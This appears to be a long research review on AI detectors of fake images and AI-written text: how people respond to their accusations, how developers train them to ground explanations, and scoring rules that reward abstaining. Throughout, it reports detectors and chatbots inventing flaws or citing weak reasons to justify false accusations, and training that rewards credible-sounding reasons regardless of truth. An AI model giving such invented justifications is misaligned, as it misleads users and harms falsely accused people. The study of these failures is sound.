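In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed people explanations based on a claim's wording alongside others based on who had shared it and how. Accuracy improved when the two agreed, but when they conflicted, people did no better than with no explanation. Some examined the conflicting reasons more closely, while others kept their existing belief.

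### Accusing a person of lying

Calling a photograph fake often implies that somebody lied, and people are usually reluctant to accuse others of lying. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether an algorithm changes this. They trained one to recognise lies in written statements and had people judge statements with money at stake. Without the algorithm, people seldom accused anyone. When they could ask for its prediction, only a minority did, but those who asked consistently relied on it to make accusations.

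One group in the experiment did not have the algorithm, another always saw its prediction, and a third could choose whether to see it. When the algorithm predicted a lie, people who had chosen to see the prediction were more likely to follow it than people who saw it automatically. Choosing may have made them more likely to follow it, but people who choose to see a prediction may also be more inclined to believe it in the first place.

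A more recent experiment seems to have found the opposite. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge statements about events such as car accidents and surgery. A fictitious AI system rated each statement on a sliding scale from deceptive to truthful, and participants answered on the same scale. When the system rated a statement deceptive, participants' answers were on average 19.4 points out of 100 closer to "truthful" than the system's. When it rated a statement truthful, their answers were only 5.3 points closer to "deceptive". The gap was wider when the system was more confident in its accusation.

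Part of this widening follows from how they measured disagreement. For example, on a scale from 0 (certainly deceptive) to 100 (certainly truthful), someone who ignored the AI system and always answered 55 would be 10 points away from a hesitant accusation at 45 and 50 points away from a confident one at 5. The gap would grow with the system's confidence even though the person's answer stayed the same. This effect doesn't explain why participants resisted accusations more than acquittals, so they probably did lean towards believing people.

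The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Von Schenk and colleagues | Loconte and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group without an algorithm | Yes | No |
| Choice whether to consult it | In one group | No |
| Participants knew its accuracy | No | Yes: 54% or 89% |
| Money depended on the answers | Yes | No |
| Explanations | None | None |

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) notes that von Schenk and colleagues didn't tell participants that their algorithm was right 67% of the time. In Loconte and colleagues' experiment, people moved 17.0 points away from the accurate system's accusations and 21.8 points away from the inaccurate one's, so disclosing accuracy probably matters.

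But the most important difference between the two experiments is the group without an algorithm. Suppose somebody would have rated a statement at 60, mildly truthful, but rates it at 35 after seeing the AI system's rating of 10. This is a new accusation compared with the rating they would have given alone, but it is also 25 points closer to "truthful" than the AI system's rating. The two experiments therefore don't really conflict, because people can partly resist an accusation and still accuse more often than they would have alone.

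Participants clearly took the AI system into account. Those given an accurate system distinguished lies from truths much better than those given an inaccurate one, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.57. The first group would have done better still by copying its system, which scored 0.90.

Neither experiment can show how people would respond to an accusation that came with reasons. Loconte and colleagues suggest that participants resisted confident accusations partly because these lacked enough justification. If so, an invented flaw could weaken that resistance by seeming to provide the justification.

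### Whether people can tell that a text detector is wrong

In *ExaGPT*, Koike, Kaneko and colleagues (2025) tested whether a detector's evidence helps people notice its mistakes. For each phrase in a text, ExaGPT finds the ten most similar phrases in a collection of human and machine writing and calculates what share came from a language model. If the average share is high enough, ExaGPT labels the text machine-written. It then shows the user the similar phrases.

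Unlike a chatbot's account of its reasoning, ExaGPT's evidence determines its verdict, but that evidence can still be weak. In one example, ExaGPT matches "The novel tells the story of a young Jewish slave" with phrases such as "The book tells the story of three orphaned sisters". Nearly all of these phrases come from machine-written texts, but people also write book summaries this way.

Koike and colleagues showed four people verdicts from ExaGPT and three other detectors, with each detector's evidence, and asked whether each verdict was right. Exactly half were right, so guessing would give 50%:

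| Detector | Evidence | Correct judgments of its verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| ExaGPT | Similar phrases from other texts | 61.5% |
| LR-GLTR | How predictable the words are | 57.3% |
| DNA-GPT | Overlaps with text that a model regenerated | 53.1% |
| RoBERTa with SHAP | Words that influenced the verdict | 47.9% |

The four judges, all language technology students or researchers, still misjudged more than a third of ExaGPT's verdicts. Each figure is based on 96 verdicts, so the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy with ExaGPT runs from about 52% to 71%. They probably did better than guessing, but they judged only four more verdicts correctly with ExaGPT than with LR-GLTR. The results also combine human texts called machine-written with machine-written texts that the detector missed.

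Even specialists who were shown genuine evidence were poor at spotting a detector's mistakes. Nobody has run the same test with a chatbot's invented reasons. The invented reasons might be easier to reject if they are plainly false, or harder if they sound more natural than a list of phrases.

### Marked regions, and flaws that people can check

Some image detectors mark the part of a picture that looks suspicious. *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022) describes an experiment in which people judged whether faces were authentic or synthetic while shown an AI system's decision, a map of the regions it had responded to, or both. People did better with systems trained using human judgments of where to look. The maps didn't identify specific flaws, however, and no experiment seems to have tested the effect of inventing one, such as by drawing a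 box around a normal hand with the caption "six fingers".

People who know what flaws to look for also find them in real photographs. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022), some participants received advice on "tell-tale signs" of fakes. They became better at recognising fakes but worse at recognising real faces, apparently because they called more faces fake. Participants often cited the same signs when explaining why they had called a real face fake. A chatbot's list of flaws might similarly affect how its user judges the next pictures they see.

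Whether people find a precise false claim more convincing than a vague one also remains untested, but Si and colleagues' experiment provides some clues. When participants correctly rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason, in 40.7% of cases, was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim about where the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave facts that supported the claim. Similarly, a claim that a hand has six fingers can visibly contradict the photograph, which would make it easier to disprove than a vague complaint.

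But a precise claim may also sound like the result of an inspection, so it could be more convincing to people who don't check. Many people believed Grok's count of Netanyahu's fingers, even though it was easy to refute.

An experiment could use one authentic photograph and four versions of the accusation:

- "This is fake."
- "This is fake because the left hand has six fingers."
- "This is fake because the skin looks unnatural."
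- "This is fake because the background is blurred," where the blur is real but irrelevant.

The experiment should also record whether participants zoom in on the picture. Suppose 40% of people believe a verdict given without a reason, and adding a reason raises this to 50%. With one answer from each person, researchers would need about 385 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Si and colleagues had 16 people per group and Clark and Lewandowsky had about 40 to 60, so they could easily have missed effects of this size.

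### After a correction

Corrections can undo the effect of false AI arguments on people's beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory, and it shifted people's beliefs in both directions. People who heard arguments for a conspiracy rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

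That is encouraging, but those participants received a correction as part of the experiment. People who see a photograph called fake in the replies to a post may never see a correction, or may distrust its source.

Other evidence suggests that corrections work less completely. Clark and Lewandowsky correctly warned some participants that the bribery video was a deepfake, but most still relied on it when judging the official's guilt. In one experiment, the average guilt rating was 0.62 after this warning, compared with −0.29 for people who saw a version in which noise hid the confession. The video influenced even people who believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky caution that because the official was fictional, some participants may have treated the video as part of the story they were supposed to judge.

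Unlike a correction, which normally follows a false claim, this warning came before the video. It also discredited a fake, whereas correcting a false accusation restores trust in something real. Doubts about an authentic photograph might linger in the same way, but the experiment didn't test this.

Feedback helps people somewhat when they judge the same material again. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), 110 people judged deepfakes and real videos, received corrective feedback and then judged them again. On one of two collections, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 68.2%. Participants changed 33% of their answers on that collection, some from right to wrong. So a person who accepts that a video is real may later doubt it again, even without a new accusation.

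### Voters, teachers and judges

Danry and colleagues' experiment is the best guide to how a voter would respond to Grok's verdict under a news photo. Like the participants, the voter reads a short verdict with reasons and usually has no evidence at hand. Wrongly calling the photo fake would probably lower the voter's belief in it, and giving reasons would probably lower it further. The size of the effect is much less certain, because participants had to read and rate every headline, while a voter can scroll past. A voter also sees other people's replies and may have a political reason to welcome the accusation.

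A teacher who pastes an essay into ChatGPT resembles the people in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment who asked for the algorithm's prediction, and may be more likely to accuse a student as a result. *Harnessing AI in Secondary Education to Enhance Writing Competence* (2024) summarises two studies in which neither new nor experienced teachers could reliably distinguish ChatGPT's texts from students', and both groups were overconfident. But a teacher can talk to the student, look at drafts and compare the essay with earlier work, which the participants in these experiments couldn't do. Having to face the student afterwards may also make a teacher less likely to make a false accusation.

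Judges have more protection in principle, because they hear both sides and can ask for the original file. The experiments with counterarguments and accessible evidence are therefore more relevant to them than those in which people see only a verdict. Judges are unlikely to be able to tell whether evidence is real just by looking at it. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which examines synthetic legal evidence, cites a study in which people often did no better than chance at recognising synthetic faces, and a large international study in which participants tended to mistake AI-generated media for human work. Judges may therefore want a detector's opinion, and the doctors' results suggest that professional training wouldn't stop them from trusting it too much.

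None of these experiments tested judges in court. Loconte and colleagues told participants to act as a judge, but the participants were members of the public who read a paragraph and moved a slider. They couldn't question the person who wrote it, and nothing happened to anyone they called a liar.

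## Training explanations to rest on evidence

To stop detectors from inventing reasons, developers have tried tying explanations to the regions that determine a verdict, training models to avoid bad explanations, rewarding convincing ones, and restricting or checking what models write. Most of these methods improved the explanations in their developers' tests, but none of the developers separately reports how well the evidence supports the explanations when the detector wrongly calls authentic content fake.

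### A map of suspicious patches

Zhang and colleagues' detector, EviDet, divides a picture into a grid of 32 × 32 patches and gives each patch a score between 0 and 1. A high score means the patch supports a verdict of fake. The scores form an "evidence map", which EviDet uses to reach its verdict and then to write its explanation.

To find suspicious patches, EviDet shrinks the picture to 60%, 75% and 90% of its size, enlarges each copy again and measures how much the fine detail has changed. Authentic photographs change most, probably because resizing disturbs camera noise and natural texture. They change about twice as much on average as fully generated images, which tend to be smoother. A neural network combines these measurements with more general visual features to score the patches.

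The classifier then gives each patch a weight of 1 plus its score. A patch with a score of 1 counts twice as much as a patch with a score of 0, but every patch still counts, so the classifier could largely ignore the map. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues added two tests to the training. The keep test suppresses the patches with below-average scores and checks whether the picture still looks fake to the classifier. The drop test suppresses the high-scoring patches and checks whether the picture now looks less fake. The penalty for failing is

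0.15 × [−log P(fake, keep)] + 0.10 × max(0, m − [P(fake) − P(fake, drop)]),

where P(fake) is the classifier's probability for the whole picture and m is the smallest acceptable fall in the drop test, which rises from 0.10 to 0.15 during training.

Suppose the classifier gives a picture a 0.95 probability of being fake, and 0.90 when it is given only the highlighted patches. The keep term is then small, about 0.11 before weighting. If the probability is also 0.90 without those patches, they hardly affected the result, and the drop term is 0.10 when m is 0.15. If the probability falls to 0.20 without them, the drop term is zero.

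After this training, suppressing the highlighted patches lowered the probability of "fake" by 0.79 on average, while suppressing the same number of random patches lowered it by only 0.05. Keeping only the highlighted patches lowered it by 0.07, but keeping only random ones lowered it no more than that, so the signs of fakery must be spread over much of the picture. The suppression test is therefore better evidence that the highlighted patches affect the verdict.

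Zhang and colleagues' main comparison probably exaggerates how much the two tests helped. They took a map from a detector trained without the tests and applied it to the detector trained with them, where suppressing the highlighted patches changed almost nothing. But in the detector the map came from, suppressing the top half of the patches lowered the probability by 0.71.

The tests also suppress a patch's features rather than its pixels. By that stage, EviDet's vision network has mixed information from across the picture into each patch, so the features for a hand may also carry information about the background. Nguyen and colleagues erased the cited region from the photograph itself, which was a stricter test of whether that region mattered.

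### Comparing each word with and without the map

To write the explanation, a language model receives the detector's features, its verdict and the map. For pictures that the detector called fake, the language model calculates the probability of each possible next word twice, once with the map and once with a blank map. It then scores each candidate word v as

s(v) = log p(v, map) + α [log p(v, map) − log p(v, blank)].

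The first term favours words that are likely anyway. The term in brackets favours words that the map makes more likely, and α, which Zhang and colleagues set to 1, controls the weight of that term.

Suppose "lighting" has a probability of 0.30 with or without the map, while "edge" has a probability of 0.20 with the map and 0.05 without it. Ordinary decoding would rank "lighting" higher. This method scores "lighting" at −1.20 and "edge" at −0.22, so it ranks "edge" higher, the word whose probability depends on this picture's map.

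On Jiang-Lin and colleagues' fakes, this change lowered CHAIR, the share of named artifacts that annotators hadn't found, from 0.73 to 0.54. The explanations also covered more of the artifacts that annotators had found, 39% instead of 25%. Both kinds of decoding gave the same verdicts, so only the wording of the explanations improved. Each explanation took about 30 seconds to generate instead of 19.

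Taken at face value, EviDet's CHAIR score of 0.54 means that more than half of the artifacts it names still lack support. But CHAIR counts every missed fake as 1, so the score for the fakes EviDet caught is probably lower. If it missed 20% of them, for example, the rest would average (0.54 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 0.43. Even so, 84% of its answers failed the stricter test of naming no false artifact.

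One reason may be that the map shows where to look but not what is wrong there. The map is also based partly on how fine detail responds to resizing, which nobody can see, while the explanations describe shadows, edges and lighting. In one published failure, EviDet found an edited stop sign, but its explanation also listed two pedestrians outside the edited area as edited and described their shadows as inconsistent.

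EviDet's training includes authentic photographs and pushes their patch scores towards zero. On its main test collection, the detector called only 1.2% of authentic pictures fake. But the keep and drop tests use only fakes that the detector correctly recognised, and CHAIR covers only fakes. Neither of the published failure cases shows an authentic picture called fake. When EviDet calls an authentic picture fake, its decoding method will favour the words suggested by a mistaken map.

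### Learning from spoiled explanations

Another approach shows a model a good and a bad explanation of the same picture and trains it to prefer the good one. The usual method, direct preference optimization, has the penalty

−log σ(β [log(π(good) / π₀(good)) − log(π(bad) / π₀(bad))]).

Here π is the model's current probability of writing an explanation, π₀ is its probability before this stage of training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly the model responds to the difference. At the start, the penalty is 0.69. If training makes the good explanation twice as likely and the bad one half as likely, the penalty falls to 0.41 with β at 0.5. The formula doesn't include the picture's actual flaws, so whether the model learns to base its explanations on them depends on how developers choose the two explanations.

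Xu, Tang and colleagues' (2026) *Explainable Deepfake Detection with Feature-robust Augmentation and Evidence-grounded Explanation Optimization* describes the system that their team, Pixel Sleuth, used to win the ACM Multimedia challenge. The team first examined an ordinary Qwen model's explanations for 1,000 pictures. The explanations left out important signs of manipulation in 68.3% of cases and added irrelevant details in 57.7%. The explanation for a picture of a football match mentioned a girl's effort to reach the ball and the wrinkles in her shirt.

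The good explanations in their training were the dataset's reference texts. To make the bad ones, a larger Qwen model removed key evidence from these texts, inserted irrelevant details, or did both. The researchers then measured how well the trained model's claims matched the references on 1,000 pictures they had set aside:

| Training | Match with reference claims (F1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
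| Imitating the reference explanations | 0.42 |
| Adding pairs with omitted evidence | 0.49 |
| Adding pairs with irrelevant details | 0.50 |
| Adding all three kinds of pairs | 0.52 |

Both kinds of spoiling helped, and the comparison is fair because every version was tested on the same pictures. But the full system's score fell from 0.52 to 0.42 on the contest organisers' hidden test.

The bad explanations also lack the kind of error that matters most for false accusations, which is citing a flaw that isn't in the picture. Xu and colleagues describe the inserted details as simulating hallucinations, but they told the Qwen model to insert details that were in the picture and had no bearing on whether it was fake. Their system therefore learned to avoid mentioning irrelevant details such as a wrinkled shirt, but it had no bad examples made specifically to cite a sixth finger on a normal hand.

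The model that writes the explanations also gets its verdict from a separate detector. That detector had an F1 score of 0.942, so roughly 11,000 of its 200,000 verdicts in the contest were probably wrong, and the explanation model had to justify those too.

Xu and colleagues did more about false accusations by training the detector itself. Training it on blurred, noisy and compressed copies of pictures raised its F1 score from 0.88 to 0.94 in their own tests, and further changes raised it to 0.97. In one of their examples, the original detector labels a degraded picture fake and the improved one correctly labels it real, which helps a photographer more than a better-written justification for the accusation would.

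### Pairs that argue for opposite verdicts

Zhou and colleagues instead made most of the bad explanations for AIGI-Holmes by asking models to argue for the wrong verdict. For an authentic photograph, the good explanation gives reasons to believe it is real, and the bad one calls it fake and lists supposed flaws. Of the methods described here, this one trains most directly against false accusations backed by invented evidence.

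But the two explanations already differ in their first sentence, "This is a real image" or "This is a fake image", so the model can learn to prefer the correct verdict without learning which flaws exist. A smaller set of 4,000 pairs deals with the reasons. For half of these, people suggested corrections to the model's own explanations, such as removing a wrong reason or adding a missing one, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the text. For the other half, vision-language models suggested corrections based on defects already known to be in the images. Zhou and colleagues tested the two sets of pairs only together, so it isn't clear which one helped.

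People compared explanations for 100 images, all AI-generated. Preference training raised AIGI-Holmes's rating from 10.67 to 11.42 on Elo, the rating system used in chess. The published algorithm starts each model at 1,000, so these are presumably the usual Elo ratings divided by 100. If so, people would prefer the new explanations to the old ones about 61% of the time.

The overlap in wording between the explanations and the reference texts rose much more, from 0.45 to 0.62. But DeepSeek-V3 had also rewritten the reference texts, so part of that gain may come from learning DeepSeek-V3's style.

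Preference training also doesn't remove reasons that are true but weak. In one example that Zhou and colleagues present as a success, a portrait of a woman is labeled fake partly because her makeup is perfectly applied, although the explanation includes the caveat that this is possible in real life. The same reason would count against many authentic studio portraits.

The explanations that AIGI-Holmes gives may also not be the real reasons for its verdicts, because the language model doesn't decide the verdicts alone. The system adds the scores of two image classifiers to the language model's own scores for the words "real" and "fake". On one benchmark, this raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.2%, so the classifiers must have changed the verdict for at least 5.8% of the images. In those cases, the language model had to explain a verdict that it wouldn't have given by itself.

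### Marked passages in writing

Creo and Ranganath's text detector, TELL, copies out a text and marks the passages that seem to reveal whether a person or AI wrote it. It labels each marked passage as a sign of one or the other, gives a reason and scores the sign's strength, then gives an overall verdict. If a passage cites an invented law and a nonexistent court case, for example, TELL marks both citations, so a teacher can look them up.

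Creo and Ranganath first trained an open model from OpenAI on about 2,300 annotated texts. GPT-5.5 wrote most of the annotations after comparing a human text with an AI-edited version of it. After this stage, the model followed the format but was only slightly better than guessing at identifying AI text, with an AUC of 0.64.

Reinforcement learning did the rest. The model annotated the same text several times, and training strengthened the choices that earned more than the others. A second language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, rated how credibly each reason explained why the passage pointed to AI or to a person, giving it a credibility c between 0 and 1. The rewards for different parts of a mark were separate:

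- Choosing the correct side, AI or human, earned c. Choosing the wrong side cost 1 − c. The published formula gives 1 − c as a reward, but the accompanying text makes sense only if it is a penalty.
- The written reason earned c multiplied by a factor for suitable length and lack of repetition.
- The strength score earned more the closer it was to c.

Suppose TELL marks a sentence in a student's own essay as a sign of AI, and Grok rates the reason's credibility at 0.9. The penalty for choosing the wrong side is only 0.1. The reason still earns a reward of 0.9 because that reward doesn't depend on who wrote the essay, so an equally persuasive reason for the right conclusion would earn no more.

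### Whether the right verdict makes the reasons true

TELL became fairly accurate, with an AUC of 0.927 on 5,000 texts it hadn't seen in training, slightly above the 0.913 of the best of 15 other detectors. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, it catches 63.8% of AI texts. If 100 of 2,000 essays were AI-written, it would correctly flag about 64 of them and wrongly flag 19 human essays, so 23% of accusations would be false. The test texts came from the same ten public collections as the training texts, and essays from a new class of students may be harder to classify.

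But rewarding correct verdicts doesn't ensure that the reasons are true. A model can learn to recognise AI text from patterns it can't describe, then write whatever reasons the judge finds credible. The judge may notice a claim that the text contradicts, but it is less able to check whether a feature is more common in AI writing than in human writing, because that requires counting the feature in both.

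Other parts of the training encouraged the model to argue for a known answer. In some reinforcement learning runs, Creo and Ranganath gave the model the text's true origin as a hint, so that it would sometimes produce the correct marks and learn from them. GPT-5.5 also had the origin when it wrote the training annotations. Creo and Ranganath told it that all texts contain signs of both AI and human authorship, and that 20% to 40% of the marks should point to the opposite origin. They wanted to keep the annotations balanced, but these instructions also meant that every human text in this part of the training data was supposed to contain some signs of AI.

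One of the paper's examples shows that a correct verdict can come with a bad reason. TELL correctly recognised the opening of the first Harry Potter book as human writing. One reason it gave was that the last sentence is awkward, "with no full stop after Dudley". The sentence continues after that word and ends with a full stop.

In other examples, the observation is correct but is weak evidence of who wrote the text. TELL flagged that 15, 12 and 9 students can't all belong to separate clubs if there are only 24 students, and treated the mistake as a sign of AI. The text was labelled as AI-written, but people also make arithmetic mistakes, and a student shouldn't be accused of cheating because of one.

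Creo and Ranganath had five language models compare TELL's comments on 200 texts with comments by human experts and judge which were more concrete, plausible, coherent, grounded in the text and open to being proved wrong. On average, the models preferred TELL's comments 72.3% of the time, with individual models ranging from 66% to 78%. One judge was the open model that TELL was built on, but its preference for TELL was close to the average. TELL's comments were also about a quarter longer, which may have helped. Creo and Ranganath acknowledge the lack of human judges as a limitation.

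The TELL paper also has no separate rating for comments on human texts that TELL wrongly flagged. The closest it comes is one example, a passage by a student who mixes Spanish words into English. The commercial detector Pangram called it 100% AI, while TELL called it human and cited the Spanish words and unusual grammar. Because TELL classified this passage correctly, the example doesn't show how it explains its own mistakes.

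When Creo and Ranganath inspected some of TELL's mistakes, they often couldn't find any specific sign of who had written the text. A person could say so without offering a reason, but TELL's training rewards it for supplying a credible one.

### Restricting the writer to measurements

Developers can also limit the information given to the model that writes the explanation. In *NOTAI.AI*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe a text detector that calculates 22 numbers for each text, including the average word length, the share of words that occur only once, the number of commas, how predictable the sentences are to a small language model, and another detector's score. A classifier made of many small decision trees turns these numbers into a probability that AI wrote the text.

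A method called TreeSHAP then calculates how much each number contributed to the result. The contributions add up to the classifier's score on a logarithmic scale, on which 2.2 corresponds to a probability of 90%. If average word length contributed 1.0, subtracting it leaves 1.2, or about 77%. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues caution that this subtraction doesn't show what the classifier would have output without that feature, because the system doesn't run the classifier again.

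A language model receives the verdict, the measurements and the largest contributions, and turns them into a short explanation. It is supposed to report only these numbers, so it has much less opportunity to invent an awkward phrase or a missing full stop. Its instructions also forbid it from claiming to know who wrote the text.

Automatic checks of 500 explanations found no features that the detector hadn't supplied and none assigned to the wrong side. Two language models also checked whether each explanation was faithful to the numbers. One accepted 98.6% of the explanations, and the other accepted 94.5% of the 454 for which it gave a usable answer.

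These two judges agreed on 93.8% of the explanations, but they would have agreed on about 93% by chance because both accepted nearly everything. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They seldom objected to the same explanations, so the error rate is less certain than either percentage suggests, and the automatic checks are better evidence.

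NotAI.AI can report its measurements accurately and still make a false accusation. The classifier wrongly flagged 71 of 1,340 human texts, or 5.3%, and for each of them NotAI.AI could accurately report the word length, the comma count and their contributions. One of the most influential measurements is the score of another detector, which gave 27.6% of human texts at least 0.5 out of 1. Citing that score may be a faithful explanation, but it gives a student nothing to check.

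### A second model as a checker

A different safeguard is to have a second model check the first model's explanation. The image detector INSIGHT does this by comparing each claim with the picture. The check should catch some plainly false claims, such as that a clearly visible hand has six fingers when it has five. It will catch fewer if the two models make the same mistakes.

Suppose a detector makes 100 claims, of which 40 are false. The checker accepts 90% of the true claims and rejects 80% of the false ones. That leaves 54 true claims and 8 false ones, so the false share falls from 40% to 13%. Now suppose that half of the false claims come from misreadings that the checker shares, such as when both models mistake the same blurred palm for a finger. The checker accepts those 20 claims and rejects 80% of the other 20. That leaves 24 false claims alongside the 54 true ones, so the false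 share is 31%.

Some evidence suggests that models share errors. Zhou and colleagues had four large models write explanations and score one another's work. Two of the four gave very similar scores, and Zhou and colleagues suggest this may be because both use a Qwen language model. The second model that Nguyen and colleagues used as a filter also let through some explanations that people rejected.

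A checker from a different company, working from the original file, would probably share fewer errors with the detector. It would do even better if it wasn't told the verdict, because a model that has been told a picture is fake may confirm the claimed flaws too readily. But models from different companies can still make the same error. Grok and Le Chat both placed the photograph of Mariam Dawwas in Yemen.

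Even a perfect checker would accept reasons that are true but weak, such as a blurred background in a photograph taken in portrait mode.

### Faithful reasons for a false accusation

A faithful explanation gives the system's actual reason for its verdict, but the verdict can still be wrong. Suppose EviDet calls an authentic photograph fake because a patch of sky is unusually smooth. The verdict could pass both the keep and drop tests, and the explanation could correctly cite the sky, but the photographer would still be falsely accused.

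Such an account has some value. If a detector flags an essay because of its long words and few commas, a teacher can compare it with the student's earlier work. If a detector turns out to rely on file formats, as DIRE did, its developers can fix it. An invented reason would lead the teacher and the developers to check the wrong thing. But the real reason helps only if someone recognises that it is a bad one, and even the specialists in Koike and colleagues' study often failed to spot a detector's mistakes from its real evidence.

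The published evaluations show little about what happens in these cases:

| System | What the evaluation compared the reasons with | Authentic content included |
|---|---|---|
| EviDet | Artifacts that people found; another system's explanations | None in the CHAIR test; 10 of 30 pictures in the comparison |
| Pixel Sleuth's system | Reference explanations | Probably part of a random sample of 1,000 |
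| AIGI-Holmes | Other models' explanations, judged by people | None of the 100 images |
| TELL | Experts' comments, judged by language models | Probably some of the 200 texts |
| NotAI.AI | The detector's own measurements | 167 of 500 texts |

In EviDet's comparison, 12 people compared its explanations with those of SIDA, an older detector. Excluding ties, they preferred EviDet's about 70% of the time, both for pointing to relevant things in the picture and for describing them accurately. Only ten of the pictures were authentic, so with an error rate near 1%, the comparison may not have included any case of an authentic picture being called fake.

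NotAI.AI's sample probably included a few human texts that the detector had wrongly flagged, perhaps nine if the 5.3% rate applied. But the judges checked only whether the explanations matched the measurements, so an explanation that matched would have passed even if the detector was wrong about the text.

Testing this properly would take more authentic material than most of these evaluations used. To collect 100 false accusations from a detector that wrongly flags 1.2% of authentic pictures, researchers would need to test it on about 8,300 authentic pictures. For NotAI.AI, they would need about 1,900 human texts. People who didn't know the verdicts could then check whether each reason is true of the content and, separately, whether it is any evidence of AI.

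For images, much of the material already exists. In the ACM challenge, the MSU team's language model alone wrote explanations for thousands of real images that its detector had called fake. A random sample of a few hundred would be enough for a first estimate of how often such explanations cite flaws that aren't there.

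## Training systems to withhold an accusation

A detector without good evidence against a photograph can decline to accuse anyone, but only if its developers offer that answer and make it worth choosing. One way to do so is through scoring. Suppose a correct accusation earns 1 point, an abstention such as "no reliable evidence" earns 0, and a false accusation costs k points. If p is the probability that the item is fake, an accusation earns on average

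p − k(1 − p),

which is more than 0 only when p > k / (1 + k).

With k = 1, the system should accuse whenever the item is more likely fake than not. With k = 19, one false accusation cancels 19 correct ones, so the system should accuse only when it is more than 95% sure.

### How strong the evidence must be

How hard it is to reach 95% depends on the base rate, b. The evidence has to be more than

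k × (1 − b) / b

times likelier to come from a fake than from a real item. If 5% of the items are fake and k is 19, that is 19 × 19 = 361. The detector in the opening example reached 18. Its 185 accusations would score 90 − 19 × 95 = −1,715 points, while a system that never accused anyone would score 0.

| Share of fakes | Needed for k = 1 (50% sure) | Needed for k = 4 (80% sure) | Needed for k = 19 (95% sure) |
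|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 19 |
| 25% | 3 | 12 | 57 |
| 5% | 19 | 76 | 361 |
| 1% | 99 | 396 | 1,881 |

A detector that catches 90% of fakes could reach a ratio of 361 by wrongly flagging at most about 0.25% of real items, instead of 5%. It could also add a second, independent test with a ratio of just over 20, because the ratios of independent tests multiply. Two flaws named by the same chatbot wouldn't count as independent, since one misreading, or the verdict itself, may have produced both.

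The mathematics doesn't determine k. Someone deciding whether to forward a joke picture may be happy with 1, but a university that could expel a student should want a much higher number.

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, a 2026 paper, credits Chow with working out in 1970 that the best policy is to answer only when confidence exceeds a threshold that depends on the penalty for abstaining. Researchers now call this selective prediction. They judge it by coverage, the share of items that get an answer, and by risk, the error rate among those answers.

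Training also needs a separate penalty for wrongly answering "real". If 5% of images are fake, a system that always answers "real" is right 95% of the time without examining any of them.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a detector gives an image a 55% chance of being fake, an accusation has an expected score of 0.55 points and abstaining scores 0, so the detector should accuse. If a wrong answer instead lost 19 points, the same accusation would have an expected score of 0.55 − 19 × 0.45, or −8 points.

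In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best answer, whatever the test-taker believes. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They also asked an open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

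The paper proposes that each question tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t / (1 − t) points. This is the rule above with the terms rearranged, so a threshold of 95% gives a penalty of 19. (For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) The paper wants mainstream benchmarks to adopt the rule, since developers would still pursue the better-known accuracy scores if only a few specialised hallucination tests used it. This argument about incentives doesn't show that a model's confidence will be accurate enough for the rule to work.

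A later version, published in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), distinguishes recurring patterns such as grammar, which models can learn reliably, from one-off details, where some errors are inevitable. The date and photographer of a news picture are often one-off details, which may partly explain why Grok's false histories of the Gaza photographs were so specific and inconsistent.

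None of the ten benchmarks tests whether content is authentic, but some detector developers use the same scoring. *ThinkFake* gives its model 1 point during training when the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. A false accusation and a missed fake therefore both score 0, as would "undecided", which matches neither label.

### Adding "undecided"

Ji and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a mix of human texts and its own. When they added "undecided" to the possible answers, its F1 score for verdicts rose from 73.48 to 79.73 out of 100, and its score for reasons rose from 67.04 to 72.04. Across all six models, the proportion of faulty explanations fell by 13.3%, which could be a relative fall or a fall in percentage points.

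Ji and colleagues suspect that being forced to choose produces some of the bad reasons, such as the contradictory ones about a formal tone.

The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the test with three answers also used a different answer key. Annotators who knew where each text came from voted on whether to keep the true label or replace it with "undecided". The correct answer for a text by a person could therefore be "undecided", and a model that called it human would be marked wrong.

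The prompt also defined "undecided" as a text with features of both human and machine writing. That definition describes the text, whereas abstention in the scoring rule depends on how sure the system is. The test didn't reward caution in itself, since "undecided" counted as an error, just as "machine-written" did, if the annotators had labelled a text human.

The models used the new answer differently. Qwen2-72B gave it often, particularly for machine-written texts, while LLaMA 3.3-70B tended to answer "human". The small Qwen2-7B gained less than three points on its own texts. So adding an option to the prompt may help, but the developer has little control over when the model uses it.

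### Thresholds set on authentic writing

A developer can limit false accusations more directly by setting the threshold on authentic content alone. Suppose a detector gives higher scores to texts that look more machine-written. The developer runs it on m texts known to be by people, and then calculates for each new text

p-value = (1 + number of those human texts that score at least as high) / (m + 1).

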